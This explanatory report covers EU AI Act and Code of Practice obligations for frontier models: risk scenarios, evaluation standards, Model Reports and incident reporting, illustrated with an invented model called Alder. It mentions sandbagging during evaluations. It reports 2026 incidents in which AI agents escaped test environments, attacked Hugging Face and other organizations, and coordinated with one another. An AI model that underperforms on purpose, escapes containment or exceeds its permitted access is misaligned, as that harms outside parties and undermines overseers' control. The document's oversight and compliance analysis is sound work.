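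Bad medical advice from Alder might harm many people, for example, but much weaker models give bad medical advice too. The company could reasonably leave this risk out unless Alder's greater abilities made the harm worse, perhaps because patients trusted it over their doctors.

For each remaining risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. In one, three skilled criminals use Alder to find an unknown flaw in hospital software, write code to exploit it, and shut down dozens of hospitals for ransom. Evaluators use the scenario to decide which of the model's abilities to test and how hard to try to draw them out, since they must do this at least as well as the attackers in the scenario could. A company that imagined only amateurs would lower this part of the standard for its own tests, although the Code separately requires state-of-the-art techniques.

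The Code doesn't specify how many scenarios a company needs. Manipulation may be the hardest risk to write scenarios for, because an influence operation can work through small effects on many people. At its third meeting, the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories chaired by the AI Office, discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

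Commitment 3 covers the analysis. The company gathers evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as research papers, expert interviews and records of past incidents. It evaluates the model, maps the steps by which the model could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm is.

An example with invented numbers shows how these factors combine. Suppose 20 criminal groups a year try to attack hospitals. Each has a 1% chance of success without Alder and a 3% chance with it, and a successful attack costs €500 million. If all 20 used Alder freely, they would carry out an extra 20 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.4 successful attacks a year on average, and expected annual losses would rise by €200 million. If safeguards kept 18 of the groups from getting useful help, the increase would be €20 million. If safeguards kept only 10 from getting it, the increase would be €100 million.

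Testing Alder can help estimate the 3% figure and how well the safeguards work. The number of groups and the cost of an attack have to come from other sources, and experts may disagree widely about both. The Code therefore also accepts a label such as "moderate", or a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high impact". A label is easier to defend than a number, but it hides the assumptions, whereas readers of the calculation can see that the case for releasing Alder depends heavily on its safeguards.

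### What makes an evaluation good enough

Appendix 3 of the Code sets the standards for the evaluations in a full risk assessment. An evaluation must have internal validity, meaning its result is accurate for the test itself. This requires enough tasks, repeated runs, and training data that doesn't contain the test questions. The evaluation must also have external validity, meaning its result is a fair guide to what the model would do outside the test. It must also be reproducible, so another team with the same data, code and settings should get consistent results.

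The evaluators also have to bring out the model's full abilities, which the Code calls elicitation. Suppose Alder solves 12 of 40 hacking tasks (30%) when it gets one attempt at each and can't run code, but 26 (65%) when it gets suitable tools and ten attempts. If the company's cyber tier starts at 50%, the first test would wrongly place the model below it. The tools should match those that customers are likely to connect to the model.

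A model may also recognise that it is being tested and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise this risk. They may also need access to the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) and to data on what happens inside the network.

Evaluators will usually need two versions of Alder. They should measure its abilities on the version with the fewest safeguards, because a refusal can be mistaken for a lack of ability. They then attack the safeguards on the version customers will use, for example with prompts designed to get around them. The Code also requires some open-ended testing, since a fixed set of tasks can reveal only the abilities someone thought to look for.

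The evaluation team must have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. The Code gives three examples of suitable qualifications: a PhD or equivalent experience, a published and widely used evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. The team also needs enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineers to find software bugs that make the model look weaker than it is. According to the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods. This is guidance, not a strict minimum, but a company that allowed only a week would need to explain why that was enough.

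In a joint article with independent experts, several AI Office officials argued that evaluations should provide meaningful information about risk without excessively burdening developers, according to MLex's *AI evaluations should avoid excessive burdens, EU officials say in joint article*.

A dated test plan would be an easy improvement. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that government institutes in an international network on AI evaluation agree that evaluators should specify what they are testing for before they design a test. Appendix 3 doesn't explicitly require this. Without such a plan, a company could decide after seeing a worrying score that the test had measured something harmless.

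External validity is probably the hardest of these standards to meet. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to make sure that results apply much beyond the specific test settings. The Stanford researcher Anka Reuel adds that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex, especially when several AI agents interact. Alder could therefore pass a careful evaluation and still behave dangerously once customers connect many copies of it, so the company should widen its safety margin.

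### When outsiders must test the model

The Code requires independent external evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the internal team, because a company's own evaluators may hesitate to delay a launch their colleagues have worked on. There are two exceptions. A company doesn't need external evaluators if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as one that has already qualified as a reference. It may also proceed without them if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but couldn't appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the lack of an external evaluator in the Model Report.

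The European think tank interface had recommended a similar rule, with an exemption only after a four-week search had failed. A company that pays badly or wants the work done in August at a week's notice may attract no applicants, and the AI Office should be reluctant to accept that as a genuine search.

External evaluators must know the field, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect trade secrets. The company must give them adequate access, information and time, by the same standards it applies to its internal team. The company may not store or analyse their prompts or the model's answers without their express permission, because it could otherwise see what they were testing and train the model to do better on it.

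The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. Financial independence is difficult to achieve when the company pays for the evaluation. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and overlooked signs of fraud. An evaluator that gets half its income from one developer has a similar reason to avoid upsetting it, even if its contract guarantees that it can reach its own conclusions. NPR reports that, without uniform rules, AI evaluators face potential conflicts of interest and an imbalance of power with the companies they assess.

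The AI Office wants to address this by scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026, which experts from 19 organisations attended. Under the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, evaluators should have:

- expertise in the risk they are testing for;
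- the skills to evaluate models for systemic risk;
- freedom from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence.

The participants mostly welcomed the proposal, but they raised some concerns, asked for clarification of the scoring system, and suggested how to score financial and management independence. The Office responded at the workshop and in a written report, which it describes as its current views. Companies can use the criteria to choose evaluators for Alder, but the Office may revise them as the field develops.

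If the Office added up the scores, outstanding skills could make up for an evaluator's serious conflict of interest. A minimum score for each criterion would prevent this, but fewer evaluators would qualify, and companies might then use the exception for failed searches more often. Accreditation, which interface also recommended, would have the same problem if the standard were high.

The scoring is for evaluators that developers hire. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) excluded the experts whom the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations. Under separate rules published on EUR-Lex, the Commission can order a developer to provide access to a model for those evaluations.

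### The Model Report

The company brings this evidence together in the Model Report required by Commitment 7, which must have five parts. The Code also requires a public summary, but only to the extent that the public needs one to assess or reduce systemic risks.

| Part | What the AI Office receives | What the public can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Description (7.1) | Architecture, training methods and data, past and expected uses, versions, intended behaviour and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) | Whatever the company chooses to describe |
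| Reasons for proceeding (7.2) | Why the risks are acceptable, with safety margins; what would invalidate that argument; how the company made the decision | Perhaps the conclusion, without the full argument |
| Evidence (7.3) | Risk estimates, all relevant evaluation results and methods, samples of the model's answers, safeguards and their limits, security, plans for the next six months | High-level results and safeguards, without sensitive details |
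| External reports (7.4) | Available reports from evaluators and security reviewers, and the reasons for choosing the evaluators or for having none | What the evaluators or the company publish |
| Changes in the risk landscape (7.5) | Relevant technical advances, such as a much more efficient architecture or reasoning that people can no longer follow | Probably little, since these advances may be trade secrets |

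Developers often release a major new model with a system card that describes the model's abilities, test results and safeguards. A company could use the card as its public summary if it covers the risk results and the safeguards. The card wouldn't have to include everything in the Model Report, because the company may remove details that would help attackers or that are commercially sensitive. The company must give the AI Office the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them.

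For each relevant evaluation, the company must provide at least five randomly chosen examples of what the evaluators asked and what the model did. Suppose Alder fails 28 of 40 hacking tasks. The system card would show a score of 30%, but an official who reads the samples might find that in two of the five, the model was close to success when the test software crashed. Five samples are too few to establish how often this happened, but they would give the official a good reason to ask for more, which the Code allows.

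The reasons for proceeding may be the most useful part, because the company has to state the conditions under which they would no longer hold. For Alder, the company might write that the cyber risk is acceptable as long as safeguards block at least 90% of attempts to get help with an attack. If later tests found that the safeguards blocked only 70%, the company could hardly argue that nothing important had changed.

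The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it releases the model. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report without delay and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must explain why the company is proceeding and how the risk landscape has changed. Customers could therefore be using the model for about three weeks before the Office sees the full test results. The Code doesn't require the Office to approve the report before release, so if an official finds a serious mistake, it will often be after launch.

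A company can produce one report for several closely linked models and can refer to information it has already given the AI Office. Smaller companies may give less detail.

### A release calendar for Alder

Business days in the calendar below are Monday to Friday, with no adjustment for public holidays. The company in the example uses the split arrangement described earlier, in which the safety team writes the risk judgement and the legal team checks and files it.

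| Date | Step | Who is responsible | Reason for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Forecast shows that Alder will exceed 10^25 FLOP | Owner of the compute ledger | Two weeks to notify start |
| 25 January | Notification to the Commission | Legal team | Deadline in the Act |
| 1 February | Pre-training and lighter tests begin | Research and safety teams | Company's plan and framework |
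| 22 February | Framework confirmed; AI Office has access by 1 March | Executive who monitors risk | Four weeks after notification |
| 30 April | List of risks and scenarios complete | Technical lead for each risk | Company's plan |
| 3–28 May | Public call for external evaluators | Safety and legal teams | 20 business days, the Code's example |
| 18 June | Contracts and test plans signed | Safety and legal teams | Company's plan |
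| 5–30 July | Full internal and external evaluations | Safety team and external evaluators | 20 business days, the Code's example |
| 13 August | Risk estimates and draft Model Report complete | Safety team | Company's plan |
| 20 August | Decision on release, after the board committee has seen the evidence | Chief executive | Must come before release |
| 7 September | Release and delivery of the Model Report | Product and legal teams | Report due by release |
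| 28 September | Last date for the full report, if the AI Office accepts a delay | Legal team | 15 business days after release |
| 7 March 2028 | Updated Model Report | Safety and legal teams | Six months after the previous report |

The schedule leaves little time to fix problems. If the chief executive decides on 20 August that the safeguards are too weak, and engineers need two weeks to improve them, a new 20-day round of tests would run from 6 September to 1 October. Alder probably couldn't reach customers before mid-October. The company doesn't have to repeat parts of the assessment that still apply, such as the biology tests if the engineers changed only the cyber safeguards. But a company that has already announced a 7 September launch will be tempted to decide that nearly all of the assessment still applies.

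The company should therefore keep the launch date private until after the decision and move the first serious cyber tests to the spring, when a bad result would be less disruptive. The lighter tests during training also help catch bad results early. They don't have to meet the standards in Appendix 3 and can run automatically, for example each time training uses another quarter of the planned compute.

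The safety team needs a near-final version of Alder by 5 July. If the research team continues to train the model through July, the evaluators will have tested a version that is outdated by September. The safety team also needs a list of every later change so that it can decide which tests to repeat.

### The lighter route for similar models

Suppose the company also plans Alder Mini, a smaller and cheaper model, for November. The company can avoid some of the work if it shows that Mini is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The comparison covers one risk at a time, so Mini might qualify for cyber offence but not for manipulation.

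Alder can serve as the reference once it has completed the full assessment, the company has found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report. The company must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes when it developed that model itself. Mini then has to meet three conditions:

- the company foresees no materially different way in which Mini could cause the harm;
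- Mini scores no higher than Alder on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible or harmless differences;
- the company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

If Mini qualifies for a risk, the company can skip the external evaluators for that risk and doesn't have to give outside researchers access after release. If Mini qualifies for every risk, the company also avoids the six-monthly updates. The company doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a model that qualifies, but it still has to write the report and justify the comparison.

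This route seems reasonable for a weaker copy of a carefully tested model. It is less convincing when the reference model is older, because any model released before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the full assessment. The company must have no reasonable grounds to think the older model's risks are unacceptable, but it may lack such grounds because nobody has examined the model closely. This probably matters little at the frontier, where few new models score as low as those of mid-2025.

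If Alder stops qualifying as a reference, perhaps after a serious attack, the company has six months to find another reference for Mini or complete the work it skipped.

### Monitoring after release

Millions of users will try things with Alder that 20 days of testing didn't cover. Measure 3.5 requires the company to monitor the model until it is retired, and to use the findings to check whether the risks are still acceptable. The company can collect complaints, reward people who report flaws, search forums and known malware for signs of misuse, and analyse usage logs in ways that protect privacy. If it runs its own chatbot on Alder, it must monitor the model there too.

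The AI Office explained to signatories in July 2026 how analysis of real use can support this monitoring and complement tests before release, CADE reported. The Office sees a role for such data in several steps of the risk assessment, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. Suppose the safety team sees in the logs that customers let Alder search for software flaws for eight hours at a time, while the July tests stopped after one hour. The team should then run longer tests, because the model may succeed at tasks it previously ran out of time to finish.

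The company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its chain of thought if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish the criteria it uses to select them. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days after they inform it, except in exceptional circumstances, such as if publication would materially increase the risk.

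The company must also update its Model Report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds include new abilities or tools, new uses, serious incidents or near misses, and better evaluation methods that cast doubt on the original results. The company must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of confirming the update.

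If the company makes the change itself, for instance by giving Alder a tool that runs code on outside servers, it must complete the new assessment and the update before customers get the tool. For other changes, it has a "reasonable amount of time", which the Code doesn't define. A company that alters its models every week needs a named person to decide which changes are material. Otherwise the product team may treat twenty small improvements as routine even though together they make the model much more capable.

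For its most capable models, the company must provide an update at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. It can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed since the last report, or if it will release a more capable model within a month.

### Records that a later reader can use

Developers prepare the Model Report in addition to the technical documentation under Article 53, for which the European Commission provides the Model Documentation Form. They use the form to describe the model and the Model Report to argue that the model's risks are acceptable. The staff who complete the two documents should take version names, training details and test results from the same records.

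Measure 10.1 also requires the company to keep, for at least ten years after release, detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its use in AI systems, the evaluations and the safeguards. It doesn't have to send them to the AI Office unless the Office asks. The company can keep the records of its processes and key decisions in different places and compile them on request. This saves work now, but compiling the records may be hard in 2035 if the people who know where they are have left.

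Each update to the Model Report needs a changelog, as framework updates do, so the company can retrace the report's history. Suppose that in 2029 criminals use Alder in a major attack, and officials want to know what the company knew on 7 September 2027. The latest report won't be enough, because the company will have updated it several times. Each version of the report also needs to identify the model it describes, since "Alder" could mean the version that evaluators tested in July, the one released in September, or the one with new tools in December.

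A sensible company would save a copy of the following on the day of the decision and prevent anyone from altering it:

- identifiers for the exact model weights, system prompt, tools and safeguards, for both the tested and the released versions;
- the test plans, the evaluation code, and the complete results with the model's answers;
- the external evaluators' reports as they delivered them;
- the Model Report, the evidence the chief executive and the board committee saw, and any written objections.

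A company could hardly prove what it knew without most of these items, though the Code doesn't prescribe this list. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes evaluation, documentation and incident reporting as one pipeline, in which incidents reveal where earlier tests fell short. Incidents can only reveal this if someone can compare them with the original tests.

The company must also decide how long to keep the weights. The Code doesn't require the company to keep them for ten years, and the company's duty to protect them ends if it deletes them securely. Deleting them removes the risk of theft but makes it impossible to repeat the tests. For a model as capable as Alder, the company should probably keep one well-protected copy while customers use the model and for some time afterwards, in case an attack is discovered late.

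## What is a serious incident, and how does a report reach the Commission in time?

If criminals used Alder to shut down a network of hospitals, the company might have two days to tell the AI Office. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets a deadline for each type of harm. Before filing a report, the company's staff have to decide whether the event counts as a serious incident and whether their model contributed to it.

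### The definition

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

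Article 55(1)(c) applies this definition to models with systemic risk and also requires their providers to report possible corrective measures. The definition fits models awkwardly because it refers to AI systems. If another company builds a diagnostic tool on Alder and the tool harms a patient, Alder's developer may be the last to hear about it.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that companies have criticised the Act for leaving many terms in the definition vague or undefined. The Commission tried to clarify some of them in draft guidance on Article 73, which covers incidents involving high-risk AI systems. According to Latham & Watkins, another law firm, the Commission considers an indirect causal link sufficient, so an incorrect medical analysis would be reportable even if the harm came only after a doctor had acted on it. For environmental damage, Freshfields reports that companies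 should consider how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether it is reversible. The guidance doesn't address GPAI models, but Article 55 uses the same defined term, so a model provider would find it hard to defend a much narrower reading.

Commitment 9 of the Code covers the same four kinds of harm as the Act's definition and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights. The Act's definition doesn't mention either, and the Code's glossary states that the Act's definitions prevail if the two conflict. A company could therefore argue that it must report a breach only if the breach causes one of the harms in the Act.

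The Code doesn't require a company to report a near miss, a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. When a company reports a serious incident, it has to include patterns of near misses only if they are probably connected to that incident. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends making near misses reportable. There is a good case for this, at least for the worst ones. If a security team stops a theft of model weights just before it succeeds, other developers could learn as much from the attempt as from a successful theft.

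### The deadlines

These are the Code's deadlines for the initial report, from the copy of the text published by the Future of Life Institute:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of weights by a person or by the model itself | 5 days |
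| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

These are probably calendar days, because the Code specifies business days for other deadlines. A company gets twice as long to report a death as it does to report a stolen model, presumably because an attack can spread while the authorities wait, and because it often takes time to work out what a chatbot contributed to someone's death. The Code allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances" but doesn't define them.

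The reporting deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which can be months after the incident. They also apply if the company only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. A company that monitors its models badly can therefore have more time to report an incident than one that monitors them well, although the bad monitoring may itself break the Code.

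The initial report must cover:

- when the incident started and ended;
- the harm and the people affected;
- the chain of events;
- which model was involved, and the material that shows its involvement;
- what the company has done or intends to do;
- what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do.

The company can add its root cause analysis later, but it should note in the report anything it doesn't know yet. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* interprets this as a duty to report what the company knows at the time. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025.

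Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the company has repaired the harm, if possible, and has taken measures to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The company therefore has some influence over when the 60 days begin, but it must keep sending updates until then. It must keep its records of the incident for at least five years.

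### From the first alert to a filed report

The Code leaves the internal procedure to the company. The procedure below would meet the Code's requirements and suit a company that splits the work between its safety and legal teams.

The first signs of an incident can come from the company's own logs, users and customers, or outsiders. The Code requires signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report problems. All these reports should go into one register. Otherwise, customer support may receive a complaint about a strange answer while the security team gets a researcher's email about the same flaw, and neither will see the connection.

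The person who opens an entry in the register should immediately stop the automatic deletion of related logs. According to the Code's recitals, information about the events leading up to an incident may be lost or overwritten by the time the company learns of it. GovAI wants the rules to specify which data developers must preserve.

An incident lead, on call day and night, then triages the event, assigning it to the most serious plausible category and recording the time. The time matters because the Code doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. If an engineer suspects at 3 a.m. on Saturday that Alder helped write malware, and the general counsel hears on Tuesday, the company could argue that it became aware on Tuesday. The AI Office would have good reason to disagree, so it is safer to count from the engineer's suspicion.

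Technical staff must next judge whether the model contributed to the harm. For the malware, they could search the logs for the conversations in which Alder wrote the code, and test whether the attackers would have needed its help. Because this work can take weeks, the staff should give a provisional answer as soon as they can on whether the model is reasonably likely to have contributed.

The lawyers check which deadline applies and whether the company must notify anyone else. If personal data leaked, for example, the company may also have to notify the data protection authorities, as the compliance website Agent Liability EU points out. The lawyers may also worry that victims will use the report in court. The Code's recitals state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but they wouldn't bind an American court. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which would give companies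 some legal protection if they report early and candidly.

A named executive, with a deputy for nights and holidays, should have the authority to sign the report. The company should tell the chief executive about it but shouldn't need their approval, since two days is too short to wait for someone who may be on a long flight. The legal team then files the report with the AI Office and any relevant national authority, and keeps proof of when it did so.

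After filing, the company has to fix the problem, reconsider its risk assessment and correct any errors. If it later finds that its model had no part in the incident, it can say so in the next report. Staff who think the company is hiding an incident can report it to the AI Office themselves. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an inbox where whistleblowers can answer follow-up questions anonymously.

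### An invented case: has someone stolen Alder?

Suppose that, a month after Alder's release, monitoring software detects an unusually large transfer from the storage that holds its weights. The table compares two companies, one whose lawyers want certainty before filing and one that files what it knows.

| Date in 2027 | The lawyers want certainty | The company files what it knows |
|---|---|---|
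| Thursday 7 October | Monitoring software raises the alert late at night | The same |
| Friday 8 October | Security staff find that someone used a stolen password and probably copied the weights; the five days start | The same |
| 9–10 October | The general counsel asks for proof that the thief can decrypt the files | The incident lead drafts a report and lists what the company doesn't know |
| Monday 11 October | Outside investigators start work | The legal team checks the draft, the named executive signs it and the company files |
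| Wednesday 13 October | The investigators find that the thief also took the decryption key; the deadline expires | The company sends the AI Office the same finding |
| Thursday 14 October | The general counsel approves the draft | Work on the fixes continues |
| Friday 15 October | The chief executive signs and the company files, two days late | Work on the fixes continues |

Nobody in the middle column was idle or dishonest. The company had a reasonable suspicion of the theft on 8 October, so the general counsel would have a weak case for saying it became aware only on 13 October, which would move the deadline to 18 October. Whether the thief can decrypt the files affects how dangerous the theft is, but the company has to report it either way, because the Code defines exfiltration as access to the weights, or their transfer out of secure storage, by the model itself or someone without authorisation.

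The company in the right-hand column must send its first update by 8 November. If it resolves the incident on 2 December, its final report is due on 31 January 2028.

If the company files early and the transfer turns out to be a mislabelled backup, the company will have alarmed the AI Office for nothing. If this happens every month, officials may stop taking its reports seriously. Filing early still seems much better than letting a real thief work on the files for a week before any authority knows.

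### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack.

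*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives the dates of the two public disclosures. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) covers what the company learned between those dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach and attributes it to an autonomous AI agent |
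| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 20 or 21 July | OpenAI informs the Commission (inferred from the other dates) |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |
| 31 July | Commission officials confirm that OpenAI informed them before it went public |

Reuters reported the officials' statement in a story carried by The Indian Express. The officials presumably meant that OpenAI had informed them before it disclosed its own role, since Hugging Face had already made the breach public. If OpenAI first made the connection on 20 July, it had until 25 July to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so it informed the Commission before the deadline.

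It is less clear whether OpenAI filed a formal report. The officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them "bilaterally", would send more information, and might face a more formal follow-up. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* calls the briefings voluntary, but that description isn't in the officials' quoted remarks. GovAI says only that OpenAI "notified" EU authorities. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission seems to have said which legal provision the notice was given under. If the notice counted as an initial report and the incident was still unresolved, the first update was due by about 18 August.

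OpenAI took longer to detect the attack than to report it. It recognised its own agents a week after the attack ended, four days after Hugging Face had described an attack by an AI agent. A developer that runs large numbers of hacking agents should probably check its own logs within hours of reading such a statement. The Code requires signatories to follow media reports but sets no deadline for acting on them.

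Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their practices. Complete incident reports would have answered much of this. The companies may have sent incomplete reports or decided that some incidents weren't reportable, or the Commission may have been checking answers it already had.

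### Other incidents in 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached three real organizations during cybersecurity evaluations. Help Net Security reports that a configuration error left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) dates the evaluations back to April. Like OpenAI, Anthropic informed the Commission before disclosing the breaches publicly. Whether it reported on time depends on when it realized what its models had done. If it discovered the breaches in a review in late July, it could have met a five-day deadline for all three.

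The Commission has clearly confirmed only one formal report, which concerns OpenAI agents that occupied a dormant German-language wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the agents were there for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, some of them messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Two days later, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but wouldn't say when. The date matters because Reuters had found that OpenAI's leadership knew about the incident weeks before the company said anything publicly.

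OpenAI may not have had to file that report. Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, on a training company's website, that the incident doesn't obviously involve any of the harms in the Act. He suggests a narrow reading of the law would have fitted badly with OpenAI's public calls for more disclosure. He also notes that the Code's suggested monitoring methods include watching public forums, which might have caught the agents sooner.

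OpenAI was also slow to report an incident that fell outside EU law. In June 2026, its models accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. If the Code had applied and the access had been a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI would have missed the five-day deadline whichever day in August it found out. It could have met the 15-day deadline for an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations only if it learned of the access on or after 26 August.

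In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI apparently informed the Commission within about a day. The victim had already disclosed the incident publicly, and journalists were bound to ask whose agent it was. The Medicare case lacked that pressure, which suggests that a company can't count on staff to escalate an unpublicized incident quickly unless its own rules set a deadline.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

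*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the breach but may not cover similar incidents in future. The duty already applied in July, although the Commission couldn't yet impose fines. Whether it covered this breach depends on whether a model involved was on the EU market, whether a harm that counts occurred, and whether the model caused it.

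The market condition is the most difficult. GPT-5.6 Sol was apparently already on the market, so OpenAI had reporting duties for it, and agents running on it took part in the attack, which may be enough to meet the condition. But according to The Next Web, OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it never released. If only that model had taken part, the case for a duty to report would be much weaker. Bastians and Herbosch may have this kind of future incident in mind.

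AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* supports the narrow reading, under which the Act covers only models on the EU market, not those that a company trains and uses exclusively for its own research. But MLex (2026) points out that the Act's exemption for research and testing before release doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a contained test. OpenAI didn't intend to test its agents on a real company, but the exemption is hard to justify from the moment they reached Hugging Face's servers, because its purpose is presumably to let researchers experiment without endangering anyone outside the laboratory.

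The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, "might constitute market placement", and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this didn't give companies enough legal certainty. He said the EU would have to update the Act if the exemption did cover escaped models.

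The Commission's position is strongest for a model the developer is preparing to release, because its guidelines already impose duties during training and Commitment 9 covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". The position is weaker for a research model the developer does not plan to sell. A single hacking test is also quite different from the internal uses that the guidelines count as placing a model on the market.

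The second condition is that the incident led to one of the listed harms. As far as is publicly known, the breach killed nobody and caused no irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems, which could amount to serious harm to property if that term covers servers and data. If they also exposed personal data, the breach might have infringed data protection obligations. Both arguments depend on how much damage the agents did, and a company that had signed nothing could reasonably dispute them.

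OpenAI has signed the Code, and Commitment 9 explicitly includes cyberattacks, which this plainly was. OpenAI could cite the glossary to argue that the Act's narrower definition prevails, but the broader reading is more convincing because the Code's recitals call for signatories to interpret it in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Under the narrower definition, a signatory wouldn't have to report stolen weights until someone used them to cause one of the four harms, which would largely defeat the purpose of the five-day deadline.

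Other legislators have set different thresholds for reporting. According to GovAI, California officials said the breach didn't meet their state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

Causation is the easiest condition to meet, because OpenAI itself attributed the attack to agents running on its models. OpenAI could blame a weakness in the test environment, but both the Act and the Code cover harm that a model causes indirectly. It is harder to establish what each of the two models did. If the unreleased model planned the attack and Sol, the model on the market, only passed on a few messages, OpenAI could argue that Sol contributed nothing important.

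The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems would help little with that question. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the guidance for assuming that a single system causes each incident. It argues that the guidance should recognise that harm can emerge from the interaction of several systems, even if none of them would have caused it alone. The Code is a little better, because a signatory must report if the "involvement" of its model led to the harm, even if the model wasn't the main cause.

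OpenAI probably had to report the breach, because it had signed the Code and agents running on a released model took part. This would be much less certain for a company that had not signed, or for an attack by an unreleased model alone. To address the second case, GovAI recommends that the reporting rules explicitly include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

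The Commission doesn't appear to have settled the question. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding for themselves how, when and what to report. Until the Commission takes a position, a developer that is unsure can file an initial report within five days and state that it doesn't believe the law required one.

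## How does the AI Office check what developers tell it?

Most of what the AI Office knows about a frontier model comes from the company that built it, through notifications, frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand further documents and test the model, and the Commission has been able to order changes and impose fines, but the Office still prefers to talk with the company first.

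### From dialogue to fines

Since 2025, the Office has held technical compliance dialogues with providers to discuss how they assess and mitigate systemic risk. The European Commission described these dialogues as the Office's "first tool of choice" and expected them to intensify after August. If a dialogue isn't sufficient, the Office may use its formal powers under Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the AI Act, which the table summarises.

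| Power | What it allows | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand the documentation required by Articles 53 and 55, or other information | The information is necessary to assess compliance, or the scientific panel needs it for its work |
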